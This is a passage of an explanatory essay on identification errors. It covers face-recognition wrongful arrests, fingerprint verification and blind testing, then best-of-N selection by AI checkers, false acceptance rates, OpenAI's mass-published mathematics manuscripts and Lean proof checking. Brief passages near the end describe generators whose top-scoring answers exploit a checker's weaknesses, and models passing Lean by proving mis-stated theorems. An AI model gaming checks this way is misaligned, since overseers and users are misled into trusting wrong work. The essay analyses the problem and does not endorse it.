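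Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and had told the police that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. According to the ACLU, the police left this out of their warrant application. They also left out that a McDonald's employee had called the culprit a "regular", and that a search of licence-plate records had found no trace of Dillon's car near the restaurant. CBS News reports a further allegation that the police never showed the victim any photographs. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

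The lineup depended heavily on the face search, although it looked like a second piece of evidence. In the ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, Dillon's lawyers argue that someone falsely matched usually looks like the culprit and will therefore stand out from the others in the lineup. The witness may then pick him because of the same resemblance that produced the software's match.

A witness's choice from a lineup can be weaker evidence when software selected the suspect for resembling the culprit. Suppose that a witness picks the real culprit 60 percent of the time. The witness might pick an innocent suspect 10 percent of the time if he looks no more like the culprit than the others in the lineup do, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6. If software selected him for his resemblance, the witness might pick him 40 percent of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.5. Starting from even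 odds, the witness's choice would raise the chance that the suspect is the culprit to 86 percent in the first situation but only to 60 percent in the second.

A lineup after a face search can still be useful. A witness who saw the culprit up close may remember something the camera did not capture. Police could also choose fillers who resemble the surveillance image as much as the suspect does. But a person who had seen only the surveillance footage would add very little, because they would be judging the same image as the software.

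ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a Kentucky lawsuit in which Alain Vizcay Osorio accuses a detective of arresting him for cheque fraud in 2024 solely because of a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to the complaint, the police department's policy already allowed face matches only as leads.

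A requirement for corroboration might not have protected Dillon, because the police could have cited the lineup as corroboration. The requirement would be effective only if it demanded evidence that does not depend on the suspect's appearance. The licence-plate search was evidence of that kind, and it gave the police no reason to think that Dillon had been there.

### How often this happens

In June 2026 the ACLU of Florida counted 15 people in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested after an incorrect face match. Kentucky was not among the ten states where it said this had happened, so Osorio may be a sixteenth. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) describes a case involving police in Fargo, North Dakota, one of the ten states. In that case, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025, and in September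 2026 she was suing for $10 million.

Calculating an error rate requires the total number of arrests that followed face searches, not just a count of known wrongful ones. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 1 in 1,000 if the total were 15,000, but 1 in 10,000 if it were 150,000. The true number of wrongful arrests is also likely to be higher than the known number, because a mistake is much easier to expose when the suspect has a good alibi. Mayfield's case ended quickly because the Spanish police found the true source of the fingerprint. The inspectors said that both men's fingerprints came to the FBI's attention through "good fortune".

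Investigations of errors also lack a comparison group. Green told the inspectors that he routinely reconsidered the latent print during the comparison, and most of his other identifications may well be correct. The Mayfield case is strong evidence that reasoning backwards can produce points that aren't there, but we can't tell from it how much this habit raises the risk of a false match.

The Mayfield case helps explain why several safeguards can fail together. Four experienced examiners wrongly identified Mayfield. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of making a false match, all four would be wrong only once in 100 million cases. But they were all looking at the same deceptive pair of prints. In the Chinese proficiency test, 28 percent of the agencies that answered made a false match on the worst pair. On a pair like that, four examiners working independently would all be wrong about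 once in 160 times. The real chance was probably higher still, because every examiner except Green already knew that someone else had made the identification.

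## Blind verification and covert testing in working laboratories

After the Mayfield error, the FBI changed how its examiners check each other's work. A laboratory in Houston goes further by mixing test cases with known answers into its examiners' normal work. The FBI's measure depends on the examiner not knowing a colleague's conclusion, and Houston's depends on the examiner not knowing that a case is a test.

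### What the second examiner sees

In an ordinary verification at the FBI, the second examiner receives the first examiner's notes as well as unmarked photographs of the latent print and the exemplar print. The verifier therefore knows the conclusion and which finger to look at, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). A blind verifier gets the photographs but not the conclusion. In a full independent re-examination, the second examiner starts from the latent print alone, decides whether it is usable, marks it for the computer, and runs a new search.

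| | Knows the first conclusion | Runs a new search | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verification | Yes | No | False matches |
| Blind verification | No | No | False matches, and false exclusions of the candidates supplied |
| Full re-examination | No | Yes | All of these, and true sources that the first search missed |

An ordinary verifier could catch false exclusions too, but the FBI requires verification only for identifications. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* explains that many other laboratories don't routinely verify exclusions either, partly because there are so many. A list of 20 candidates can produce 20 exclusions, so checking them all would roughly double the comparison work.

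Even a blind verifier can't identify a source who isn't on the candidate list. If the first examiner marked the latent print badly and the software left the true source off the list, a verifier who receives the same list will correctly exclude everyone on it.

### How often a second examiner repeats an error

Participants in the FBI's 2011 and 2025 tests worked without seeing each other's answers, so their results give a rough idea of what blind verification would catch. In 2011, nobody repeated any of the six false matches. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports that other examiners judged those six pairs 143 times. On five of the pairs, most examiners correctly excluded the print, and on the sixth, most were undecided.

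False exclusions are harder to eliminate. The last row of this table comes from a similar test on shoeprints, reported in *Accuracy, reproducibility, and repeatability of forensic footwear examiner decisions* (2022).

| Test | False matches repeated by another examiner | False exclusions repeated by another examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, 2011 | None | 19% |
| Fingerprints, 2025 | None | 15% |
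| Shoeprints, 2022 | 1.1% | 19.9% |

A blind second examination would catch about 80 to 85 percent of false exclusions. In the 2011 test, the 72 participants who later took a retest wrongly excluded 8.8 percent of the true sources they compared. Ulery and colleagues estimate that blind verification of every exclusion would cut this to 1.7 percent, leaving about 19 percent of the false exclusions undetected.

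"Catch" means only that the second examiner doesn't make the same mistake. The retest, about seven months after the first test, included 226 mated pairs that the same examiners had wrongly excluded. They repeated the error on 68 pairs (30 percent) and identified the true source on 47 (21 percent). On the rest they were inconclusive or called the latent unusable, so a second look often shows that something is wrong without giving the right answer.

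The examiners repeated their own false exclusions 30 percent of the time, more often than a colleague would have made the same error (19 percent). Ulery and colleagues explain that some examiners make a disproportionate share of these errors, so a randomly chosen colleague is usually less error-prone than the person who made the mistake.

Second examiners also fail to reproduce many correct decisions. They repeated the first examiner's identification 85 percent of the time when the first examiner had rated the comparison as medium difficulty or easier, and 55 percent of the time when it was rated difficult. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 identifications, of which 5 are wrong, and blind verifiers reproduce 85 percent of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones. The verifiers will dispute the 5 wrong identifications and about 149 correct ones. The test prints were deliberately poor, so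 a real laboratory should see fewer disputes, but most will still involve correct identifications.

### Why errors on hard prints repeat

If every pair were equally hard, one examiner's mistake would not help predict whether the next examiner would make it too. In the 2011 test, examiners wrongly excluded 5.3 percent of all mated pairs. If their errors had been independent, two examiners would both have wrongly excluded the same pair 0.3 percent of the time (5.3 percent of 5.3 percent). The estimate from the actual answers was 0.85 percent, about three times as high.

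The difference arises because some pairs mislead far more examiners than others. On one mated pair with a badly distorted exemplar, 15 of 18 examiners excluded the true source and none identified it. If one of those 15 had asked another of the 18 for a blind second opinion, the chance of getting the same wrong answer would have been 14 in 17.

Write *e* for the share of examiners who get a particular pair wrong. The chance that a second examiner repeats a randomly chosen error is

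$$\frac{\text{average of } e^2}{\text{average of } e}$$

This equals the average error rate only if *e* is the same for every pair. In the earlier example, where 1 nonmated pair in 100 is falsely matched by 22 percent of examiners and the rest by none, a second examiner will repeat 22 percent of the false matches, because they all involve that one pair.

The absence of repeated false matches in the FBI's tests is therefore less reassuring than it looks. The two tests included 375 nonmated pairs in total. If 0.8 percent of the nonmated pairs that examiners see were deceptive enough to fool a quarter of examiners, there would still be a 5 percent chance that the tests included none of them. Yet those deceptive pairs alone would produce a false match rate of 0.2 percent across all nonmated pairs, as high as the 2025 rate. If false matches on ordinary pairs added another 0.1 percent, two-thirds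 of all false matches would be on deceptive pairs, and a second examiner would repeat about one false match in six.

Even in that pessimistic example, blind verification would catch five out of six false matches. But nearly all the false matches it missed would involve close lookalikes, which are the pairs that a search of a very large gallery is best at finding.

The Miami-Dade test produced more false matches, 42 in all, but they are harder to interpret. Pacheco and colleagues sent 17 of them to other examiners for verification, and none of those examiners agreed with the match. Many of the 42 may have been clerical errors, which a verifier should easily notice. But not all of them can have been, because examiners repeated 31 percent of their own false matches when they saw them again.

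### When the verifier knows the first conclusion

Blind verification makes sense if a verifier who knows the first conclusion is likely to go along with it. The results of an experiment by Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), reported in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, were more complicated. The researchers asked 43 fingerprint experts and 86 medical students to judge the same six pairs of prints.

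Sixteen of the experts received a worksheet supposedly completed by an internationally known examiner in a real case, along with an official report of that examiner's conclusions. Another 12 received conclusions that supposedly came from an ordinary trained examiner. The remaining 15 saw only the prints. The researchers divided the students into three groups in the same way.

The supplied conclusions influenced both experts and students, but the students more strongly. The experts became more reluctant to declare an identification. Experts who saw someone else's conclusions made 4 errors, while the students made 46, which was over three times as many per person. This comparison shows the value of expertise, but it doesn't show that seeing the conclusions reduced the experts' errors.

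If experts in casework reacted the same way, hiding the first conclusion from verifiers could let more false matches through, though it would also lead to fewer disputes over correct identifications. But the experts knew they were in an experiment, and fingerprint examiners had heard a good deal about bias since the Mayfield case. They may have suspected that a worksheet from a famous colleague was meant to mislead them.

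Pacheco and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed verifiers two earlier conclusions instead of one. These verifiers agreed with only 73.0 percent of correct identifications, compared with 94.2 percent in the other verifications. They rejected or left undecided 96.5 percent of false identifications. The two groups judged different latents, so harder prints could explain the lower agreement.

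In casework, verifiers who know the first examiner's conclusion seem to defer to it. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a European study of firearms casework in which the odds that a verifier disagreed were five times higher when the verifier was blind. If 2 percent of ordinary verifiers disagreed, for example, about 9 percent of blind ones would. The difference was larger when the first examiner had a higher professional status than the verifier, which is hard to explain except by deference.

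Nobody knew the true answers in those cases, so in the extra disagreements the verifiers may have caught errors, made new ones, or done both. Scurich and Albright nevertheless call verification by someone who knows the first conclusion "worse than ineffective", because it makes one opinion look like two. They are right that such agreement is weak corroboration, but "ineffective" is too strong, because verifiers in Miami-Dade rejected nearly all the false matches they saw even when they knew two earlier conclusions.

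Knowing a colleague's conclusion can push a verifier towards it or away from it, perhaps depending on whether the verifier suspects a test. Either way, a laboratory that wants to treat the second opinion as separate evidence has a strong reason to hide the first from the verifier, but there is much less support for the claim that blinding reduces errors in casework.

### What the FBI changed after Mayfield

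Before the error, FBI examiners could choose their own verifiers and discuss the case with them. If a verifier declined to confirm an identification, a supervisor could pick another verifier without leaving any record. By 2011 supervisors chose all verifiers, who had to document their own examinations on unmarked photographs.

The FBI also introduced blind verification for some conclusions. It is compulsory when a case contains only one identification, only one exclusion or only one inconclusive result. A lone identification carries the highest risk of a false match because no other prints support it, so it gets an ordinary verification as well. The print in the Mayfield case would now qualify for blind verification. The rule covers lone exclusions and inconclusive results partly so that blind verifiers can't assume the first examiner found a match.

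Examiners must also use blind verification for any identification reached after a dispute, and when they change their minds about whether a single print they have already reported is usable. Supervisors can order it for other difficult prints.

The FBI takes several steps to keep blind verifiers from guessing the first examiner's conclusion. Verifiers come from a different team, so they are less likely to have overheard anything about the case. They receive only one copy of the latent print, because extra copies could suggest an identification. They also receive photographs of the exemplars instead of images from the search screen. Examiners told the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General that they could not guess the first conclusion.

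An FBI review team originally proposed adding a decoy latent and a decoy exemplar to each blind verification package. Up to 10 percent of packages would have contained a challenging pair that nobody had identified. The laboratory tried to make decoys but found it difficult and slow, and adopted the rule about lone conclusions instead. The rule fits more easily into casework, but it does not measure how often verifiers miss an error, because nobody knows the true answer in a real case.

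The inspectors were also uneasy about how the laboratory settles disagreements. The two examiners first exchange notes and talk, and if they can't agree, the dispute goes up the chain of command. The inspectors wanted new examiners to start afresh instead, because one examiner might be "talked into" agreeing. The FBI kept the discussions but agreed to record every dispute in the case file, including those that examiners settle informally.

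Disagreement had been extremely rare before 2004, but every examiner the inspectors interviewed for the follow-up had been in at least a few disputes. This is modest evidence that verification had become a more serious check, although it relies on what examiners told official inspectors.

Blind verifiers at the laboratory also re-examined 174 old identifications, each from a computer search for a single print, and confirmed all of them. Even if a second look exposes every error, finding none in 174 cases is consistent with a true error rate as high as 1.7 percent. The same lookalike prints could also have fooled both the original examiners and the verifiers.

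Such safeguards can easily lapse, as happened with a separate review of cases in which prisoners faced execution. The Department of Justice sent the FBI a monthly list of these prisoners so that its laboratory could recheck any fingerprint work in their cases. The lists stopped in February 2008, and nobody took over when the employee who prepared them went on leave the next month. The laboratory later checked the cases of 144 people executed since then. It had handled evidence in 15 of them and found no errors.

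### Recording a judgement before seeing more

Under another FBI reform, the first examiner must now mark what they see in the latent, and record any signs of distortion, before looking at an exemplar. If they notice something new during the comparison, they must mark it on a second photograph to preserve the original reading. When a difficult comparison ends in an identification, they must also record how they explained any differences and what physical evidence supports each explanation.

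This is a simple form of *linear sequential unmasking*. The examiner first records a judgement based on the trace alone. A colleague or a computer then reveals further information in a set order, and the examiner documents any change of mind and the reason for it. With a latent print, the examiner might know from the start what surface it came from, see the exemplar next, and learn a colleague's conclusion last or not at all.

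The procedure is meant to prevent the kind of backwards reasoning that inspectors found in the Mayfield case. That reasoning occurred even though part of Green's first reading was already on file from the computer search, so a record alone doesn't prevent it. Someone has to compare the first reading with the later one and treat late additions with suspicion. The FBI urges caution about late additions in its training materials, but the rules do not require examiners to give them less weight.

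One objection is the time the paperwork takes, since most searches end without an identification. The inspectors themselves had suggested letting examiners make a quick comparison first and complete the paperwork only if a candidate looked promising, but the FBI's rules contain no such exception. Staged disclosure also requires someone to withhold the information, which may be difficult in a small laboratory.

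Another objection is that some of the hidden information is useful. For example, an examiner who doesn't know how the laboratory processed a latent print may misread ridges that have come out light instead of dark. The laboratory can easily solve this by telling the examiner the surface and the processing method at the start.

The exemplar is more difficult because it can both help and mislead. It may draw the examiner's attention to a real detail they overlooked in a smudge, or to one that isn't there. Showing the exemplar later doesn't help the examiner distinguish the two, and Kokje found the same trade-off when delaying a computer's advice about faces.

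These practices were also far from universal when the inspectors wrote in 2011. They noted that some other laboratories did not require a complete analysis of the latent print before the comparison. According to the paper on the 2011 test, blind verification of exclusions was even rarer than ordinary verification of them.

### Covert tests in Houston

A laboratory can follow all these rules and still not know how often its answers are wrong. To find out, it needs cases with known answers, preferably ones its staff take for real work. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, began inserting such *blind proficiency tests* in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how it does so.

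Staff from a separate quality division invent a crime, a suspect and an address, and get a real police case number. For a fingerprint test, a volunteer presses a finger on a smooth surface, sometimes twisting it to distort the print. The staff develop the print with powder, lift it with tape and stick it to a standard police card. The volunteers' reference prints are in a local database under false names, so a search can find them. Police officers let the laboratory put their names on the requests. The laboratory tells them once it has done so, in case an examiner calls with questions.

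Covert tests work only if analysts have little direct contact with the people who request their analyses. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes the centre's case managers, who act as intermediaries between the police and the analysts. Besides making covert tests possible, this separation keeps potentially biasing details of real cases from the analysts.

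By the end of 2018 the centre had inserted 973 cases and completed 901. These totals include 40 completed blind verifications in firearms cases, where the examiners knew they were doing blind verifications. Analysts recognised 51 of the other 861 completed cases as tests, or about 6 percent.

| Type of work | Completed tests | Recognised as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol and drugs | 381 | 13 |
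| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 |
| Developing fingerprints | 34 | 3 |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 |
| DNA, phones, audio and video | 30 | 0 |

Analysts recognised tests by small details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their other hand. One firearms examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it. Analysts win a gift card for spotting a test and pay a dollar for a wrong guess. They may have recognised more tests than they reported, but the gift card gives them a reason to report their suspicions.

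The centre rated all 901 cases satisfactory, but examiners could pass without finding the right answer. For example, if the software failed to return the volunteer's print, the examiner passed by reporting no match. Some unexpected results came from mistakes by the people who made the tests. In one case, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample meant to contain only cocaine, and the quality staff discovered that they had contaminated it themselves.

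The tests did expose faults in procedure. Two people missed a ticked box asking for fingerprint work on a drug package, and the request was lost. An analyst who copied text messages from a phone by hand captured only parts of them. The centre changed its procedures after both cases. A declared test of one examiner's judgement would probably not have revealed either problem.

CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2021), from a US research centre for forensic statistics, gives more detail on 376 fingerprints from 144 covert cases over two years. Examiners made no false matches, and only two false exclusions when the search had returned the right candidate. They reported no match for 41 percent of the prints, although the source was in the database. Most of these misses came from the search, which put the true source among its top ten results only 41.7 percent of the time.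 A blind verifier given the same list could not have corrected them, but a full re-examination might have if the second examiner had marked the print differently.

The absence of false matches is encouraging but limited evidence. Examiners searched more than 92 percent of the prints, so the true source must have been missing from the top ten in about 200 searches. Finding no false matches in 200 such searches is consistent with a false match rate of up to about 1.5 percent per search. The database was also local, and close lookalikes should be rarer there than in the FBI's.

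The test prints were also probably of better quality than those in real cases. In the centre's 2018 casework, examiners considered only 44.8 percent of latent prints good enough to search, according to CSAFE's *Latent Print Comparison and Examiner Conclusions* (2020).

Supplies for the covert tests cost about $30,000 in 2018, nearly all of it for blood samples. The declared tests, which the centre bought from outside, cost $28,000. For fingerprints alone, the covert supplies cost $20 and the declared tests cost $6,060. These figures exclude staff time, which is the larger burden. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time employees.

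Laboratories need declared tests for accreditation, but the results of these tests are a poor guide to performance in casework. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that declared tests don't resemble normal cases in their packaging or paperwork, and that analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested. In a national study published in 1977, laboratories received both declared and disguised samples, and made more errors of both kinds on the disguised ones.

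Declared tests also tend to be easy. Scurich and Albright report that error rates on a leading company's firearms tests are generally 1 percent or less, and that its president has admitted to commercial pressure to make tests easier. In 2023 the company sent out a harder test, in which three of the bullets came from a single gun that was not the gun in question. Examiners wrongly matched them to the gun in question 19.2 percent of the time. At least one examiner who made this error had asked a colleague to verify the result, and the colleague, who knew the examiner's conclusion, had agreed.

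The earlier tests would have been no harder if examiners had not known they were being tested. Houston's fingerprint tests are well disguised, but they include a close non-match only if the search happens to find one. To learn how its examiners handle close non-matches like Mayfield's print, the centre would have to plant them, and the FBI gave up making decoys because it took too long.

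## AI checkers that select from many candidate outputs

Convincing lookalikes take fingerprint laboratories a long time to make, but a language model that attempts one problem many times produces convincing wrong answers as a by-product. Developers ask for many attempts because one may be right even if most are wrong. In *best-of-N selection*, a model generates N answers to a problem and a checker selects one to submit. The checker may be a set of tests that a program has to pass, another language model, or a *reward model*, which scores each answer for quality.

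*Coverage* is the chance that at least one of the N answers is right. It rises with the number of attempts, which led to hopes that a cheap model could match an expensive one by trying often enough. But the system submits only one answer, and the checker may pick a wrong one.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave an early account of this problem. They ran models on short programming tasks, using each task's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to determine whether the programs were correct. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program that also rounded every number down to a whole number passed the original tests because they contained no fractions.

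More attempts do not make such a program less likely to pass. If 90 percent of the programs that pass are right, a model can't exceed 90 percent accuracy however often it tries. Stroebl and colleagues found that some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, no matter how many attempts they made.

They also counted the harm from wrong programs. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing cost nothing. When the harm was greater still, making no attempts could be best. When errors did little harm, the best number was much higher for some models. These results come from short programs and models that are now old.

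### The success formula

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for the chance of submitting a right answer. For one problem, let *p* now stand for the chance that an attempt is right, τ for the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and *f* for its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The chance that an attempt is both right and accepted is

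$$a=\tau p$$

and the chance that the checker accepts it, right or wrong, is

$$s=a+f(1-p)$$

Suppose that the system submits the first answer the checker accepts, or picks one of the accepted answers at random, which gives the same result. If the attempts are independent, the checker rejects all N with probability (1 − *s*)^N, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^N. An accepted answer is right with probability *a*/*s*, however many rejections came before it. The chance of submitting a right answer is the product of the two:

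$$S=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

As N grows, the part in brackets approaches 1 and *S* approaches *a*/*s*, the checker's precision on that problem. For a checker that accepts 90 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that one attempt is right | Attempts | At least one is right | Checker accepts something | System submits a right answer |
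|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 9% |
| 10% | 10 | 65% | 77% | 51% |
| 10% | 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1% | 41% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 99.5% | 1.8% |

On the easier problem, success levels off at 67 percent. On the harder one, the checker almost certainly accepts something within 100 attempts, but about 98 percent of what it accepts is wrong.

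More than nine times in ten, the 100 attempts at the harder problem include no right answer, so checking them is like searching a gallery that doesn't contain the true source. If *p* is zero, the chance of accepting at least one wrong answer is 1 − (1 − *f*)^N, which is also the formula for the chance of at least one false match in such a search.

Making more attempts at a problem differs from enlarging a gallery in an important way. A gallery holds at most one true source (leaving aside duplicate records), so a larger gallery has more strangers for the same single true match. Extra attempts, however, bring right and wrong answers in the same proportion as before. The hundredth attempt is no more misleading than the first, and under this rule the system doesn't look for the most convincing attempt. More attempts therefore raise the chance that the checker accepts something, without lowering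 its precision on that problem.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but models often repeat answers, and Iyengar notes that the formula doesn't account for near-duplicates. If all 100 attempts were copies of one wrong answer and the checker always gave copies the same verdict, the chance of a false acceptance would be 5 percent instead of 99 percent.

### Easy and hard problems together

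Precision stays the same on each problem but falls across a mixture of easy and hard ones. Suppose the same checker handles 1,000 problems. An attempt is right 50 percent of the time on half of them and 0.1 percent of the time on the other half.

| Attempts allowed per problem | Right answers submitted | Wrong answers submitted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 37 | 86% |
| 4 | 439 | 117 | 79% |
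| 10 | 477 | 226 | 68% |
| 100 | 482 | 515 | 48% |

The system soon finds an answer the checker accepts for nearly all the easy problems, so later attempts go almost entirely to the hard ones, where most accepted answers are wrong. Raising the limit from 10 attempts to 100 adds about half a dozen right answers and nearly 290 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit in this example is four attempts. Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of wrong programs among those that passed rose as they allowed more attempts.

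Real problems do vary this much in difficulty. Iyengar analysed 10,000 attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, at each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The model was right in 27 percent of attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have given 96 percent coverage. Actual coverage was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

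With enough attempts, the model produced at least one correct answer for 98 percent of MATH problems, but its most frequent answer was correct for only about 43 percent. Majority voting can't recover a correct answer that the model finds once in a thousand attempts, because a common mistake will outnumber it. The gap may overstate what a better checker could achieve, since a model that tries thousands of times can reach the right final number by faulty reasoning.

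### Submitting the highest score

Many systems rank the answers by score and submit the top one, so they behave more like a fingerprint search than a system that picks any acceptable answer. What matters then is how often answers with the very highest scores are right. If *g*₁(*y*) and *g*₀(*y*) are the densities of score *y* among right and wrong answers, the share of answers with that score that are right is

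$$\frac{p\,g_1(y)}{p\,g_1(y)+(1-p)\,g_0(y)}$$

As the number of attempts grows, the winning score moves towards the top of the range, and the system's success rate approaches the value of this expression there. That value may be higher or lower than the average precision of all acceptable answers. Suppose that 10 percent of attempts are right and the checker gives one of three scores:

| Score | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers | Precision at this score |
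|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 2% | 36% |
| Medium | 80% | 3% | 75% |
| Low | 10% | 95% | 1% |

A system that accepts both medium and high scores has the same error rates as before, and its success rate levels off at 67 percent. A system that submits the highest-scoring answer, breaking ties at random, succeeds 48 percent of the time with 10 attempts, 54 percent with 20 and 38 percent with 100. Here, more attempts do lower precision, because they make it more likely that one of the few high-scoring wrong answers will appear and be selected. If only 0.1 percent of wrong answers scored high, precision among high-scoring answers would be 92 percent, and choosing the highest score would be the better rule.

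With real scores, submitting the highest-scoring answer can work better or worse than relying on language-model judges. Iyengar tested Weaver, which combines scores from many weak checkers. On a set of 500 MATH problems, submitting the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86 to 93 percent success, compared with about 81 percent when language-model judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it gave about 43 percent, worse than a single judgement by one language model (46 to 49 percent).

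With 16 attempts at repairs to real software, choosing the highest-scoring attempt beat the best fixed threshold by 4.4 points. But Iyengar counts an unanswered problem the same as a wrong answer, which favours a rule that always submits something.

Choosing the highest-scoring answer is especially risky if developers trained the generator to score well on the same checker, because most of the top-scoring answers could then be ones that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

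### Better generators and false acceptance

Iyengar also compared the wrong programs that 17 models wrote for HumanEval, one of the two benchmarks that Stroebl and colleagues used. The original tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those by GPT-4o. Ranking the models by ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by false acceptance rate (a rank correlation of 0.97).

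This seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues, who found that weaker models had more "false positives". They were measuring the share of accepted programs that were wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted. Suppose that a weak model is right 10 percent of the time and a strong one 90 percent, that the tests pass every right program, and that they accept 1.5 and 31 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 programs each, the results would be:

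| | Wrong programs | Wrong programs accepted | All programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 900 | 14 | 114 | 12% |
| Strong model | 100 | 31 | 931 | 3% |

The strong model's accepted programs are more trustworthy because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though each mistake is much more likely to be accepted. Its incorrect programs are probably closer to working ones and fail only in unusual cases that a short set of tests leaves out. That would make them similar to close non-matches in forensics.

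For checkers that give scores, much of the rise may come from a threshold that no longer suits the generator. Iyengar compared wrong answers by a large and a small Llama model on MATH problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar reset the threshold separately for each Llama model so that 90 percent of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, about as many as expected by chance.

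This happens because the larger model's answers score higher whether they are right or wrong, so keeping the same threshold makes the checker more lenient. Similarly, in face recognition, a single threshold gives very different false match rates for different groups of people.

This evidence is narrower than the finding about tests. It covers only two generators from one family, and it counts how many reward models favour each generator without showing by how much. It also doesn't help with a pass-or-fail test, which has no threshold to move. In either case, developers who replace the generator can't assume that the checker's old error rates still apply, and need to measure them again on answers they know to be right or wrong.

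### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 and special cases for another 27 percent.

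Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. The selection was therefore mainly across problems, whereas best-of-N selection usually chooses among many attempts at the same problem. But an agent can try and discard many approaches in a single run. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computing effort per result as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. One reported attempt may include many uncounted ones, as when an examiner slides a wire along a blade to look for a match.

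Because OpenAI tried 4,000 problems, more of its 372 published results may be wrong than if it had tried fewer. As an illustration, if every unsuccessful attempt ended in a wrong proof and 1 percent of wrong proofs got through the checks before publication, about 37 of the 372 results, or one in ten, would be wrong. If OpenAI had tried only 400 problems and published the same number of results, the expected number of wrong ones would be less than one.

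The known errors are far fewer than 37. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research mathematics. These counts are minimums because they include only the errors found by then.

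About 45 percent of the papers came with some code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who works with Lean. None of the three withdrawn papers included Lean code. That alone is weak evidence for Lean, since a single paper chosen at random would have had no Lean code more than half the time. The way Lean works is a better reason to trust the checked proofs.

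### What a proof checker settles

A proof in Lean spells out every step in a formal language, and a small program called the *kernel* confirms that each step follows from what came before. A sign error that breaks the argument can't get through. The false acceptance rate for proofs is then practically zero, so *a* and *s* are equal and the success formula becomes

$$S=1-(1-\tau p)^N$$

If the checker never accepts a wrong proof, the success rate can approach 100 percent with enough attempts. On a problem where one attempt in 1,000 is right and the checker accepts 90 percent of right proofs, the model succeeds 59 percent of the time with 1,000 attempts and 99 percent of the time with 5,000. If the checker also accepted 5 percent of wrong proofs, the success rate could never exceed 1.8 percent. Rejecting some right proofs does little harm here because the model can keep trying.

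Epoch AI, a research group, requires formal proofs in a benchmark of open mathematical problems for this reason. The kernel, the comparison tool, and the isolated environment around it must still be trustworthy. Lean's kernel has had a bug, as Xena notes, so the false acceptance rate is close to zero but not exactly zero.

A proof checker can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean version doesn't exclude zero, so it is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as grammatical but will never accept a proof of it.

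That mistake is harmless because it makes the theorem impossible to prove. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous, since Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. If a model writes both the statement and the proof and keeps trying until Lean accepts something, selection will favour mistakes of this kind. Epoch AI's benchmark avoids the problem by fixing the statement in advance and asking the model to prove either that statement or its negation.

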